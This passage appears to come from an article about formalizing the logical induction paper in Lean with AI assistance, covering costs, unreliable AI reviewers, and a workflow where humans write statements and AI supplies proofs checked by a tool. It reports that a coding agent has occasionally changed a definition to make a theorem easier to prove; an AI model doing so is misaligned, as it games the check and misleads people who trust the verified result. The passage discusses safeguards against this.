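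Logical induction is an exception to the applicant's complaint, though. It is one of the few theories in the field with complete definitions, so it is ready to formalize, unlike most of the others. The objection is also much weaker if only part of the paper is formalized. Formalizing the definitions and the general existence theorem might cost as much as a few months of one person's salary, and any later work on the theory could use them. Formalizing dozens of theorems about behaviour is harder to justify while so few people are using them. Formalizing those theorems as new projects need them would avoid paying for ones that nobody uses.

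The other objection is that cheap formalization produces a lot of Lean code that nobody has read carefully. Google DeepMind warns users of its catalogue that although the kernel has checked the proofs, people still need to verify that the formal statements match the papers. The applicant on Manifund has seen Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, occasionally change a definition to make a theorem easier to prove. If it changed the definition of exploitation, the verified theorem could be about a different criterion that is still called logical induction.

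AI reviewers are not yet a dependable safeguard. Lean Pool used one to judge, among other things, whether formal statements matched the advertised results. Ilin found that when it reviewed the same submission more than once, two reports agreed in only 37 of 69 comparisons. Some of the disagreement may be legitimate, because contributors could have changed their code between reviews and the archive changed the reviewing model. Thorough reviews are also expensive. Early reviews had a median cost of about 20 cents, but the median was $89 for six later reviews in which the AI read large submissions in full.

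Separating the statements from the proofs helps, because a model that doesn't have to finish a proof is less likely to make the theorem easier. *AIProver* (2026), an AI system that translates research mathematics into Lean, includes a stage that prompts the model to write only the formal statement. The prompts also tell the model to use a library definition only if it matches the paper's meaning exactly. This matters for logical induction because Mathlib's definition of polynomial time, applied to the day number in binary, would give traders far too little time.

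The applicant on Manifund proposes a stricter division of labour. A person writes the definitions and theorem statements in Lean, with `sorry` in place of the proofs, and adds small lemmas that test the definitions. AI systems then supply the proofs in a separate file, and a tool called Comparator checks that they prove exactly the statements in the first file. The applicant notes that this works best when the statements are short compared with the proofs. Logical induction suits this approach because its proofs are many times longer than its definitions.

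The paper's examples would make good test lemmas. A trader who buys a share of "1 + 1 = 2" every day at 50 cents must exploit the market, and a trader who does the same with a sentence that the deductive process never settles must not. Another lemma could state that some efficient trader orders shares of n different sentences on day n. This is trivial under the paper's definition, but the lemma would fail if the file mistakenly encoded day numbers in binary.
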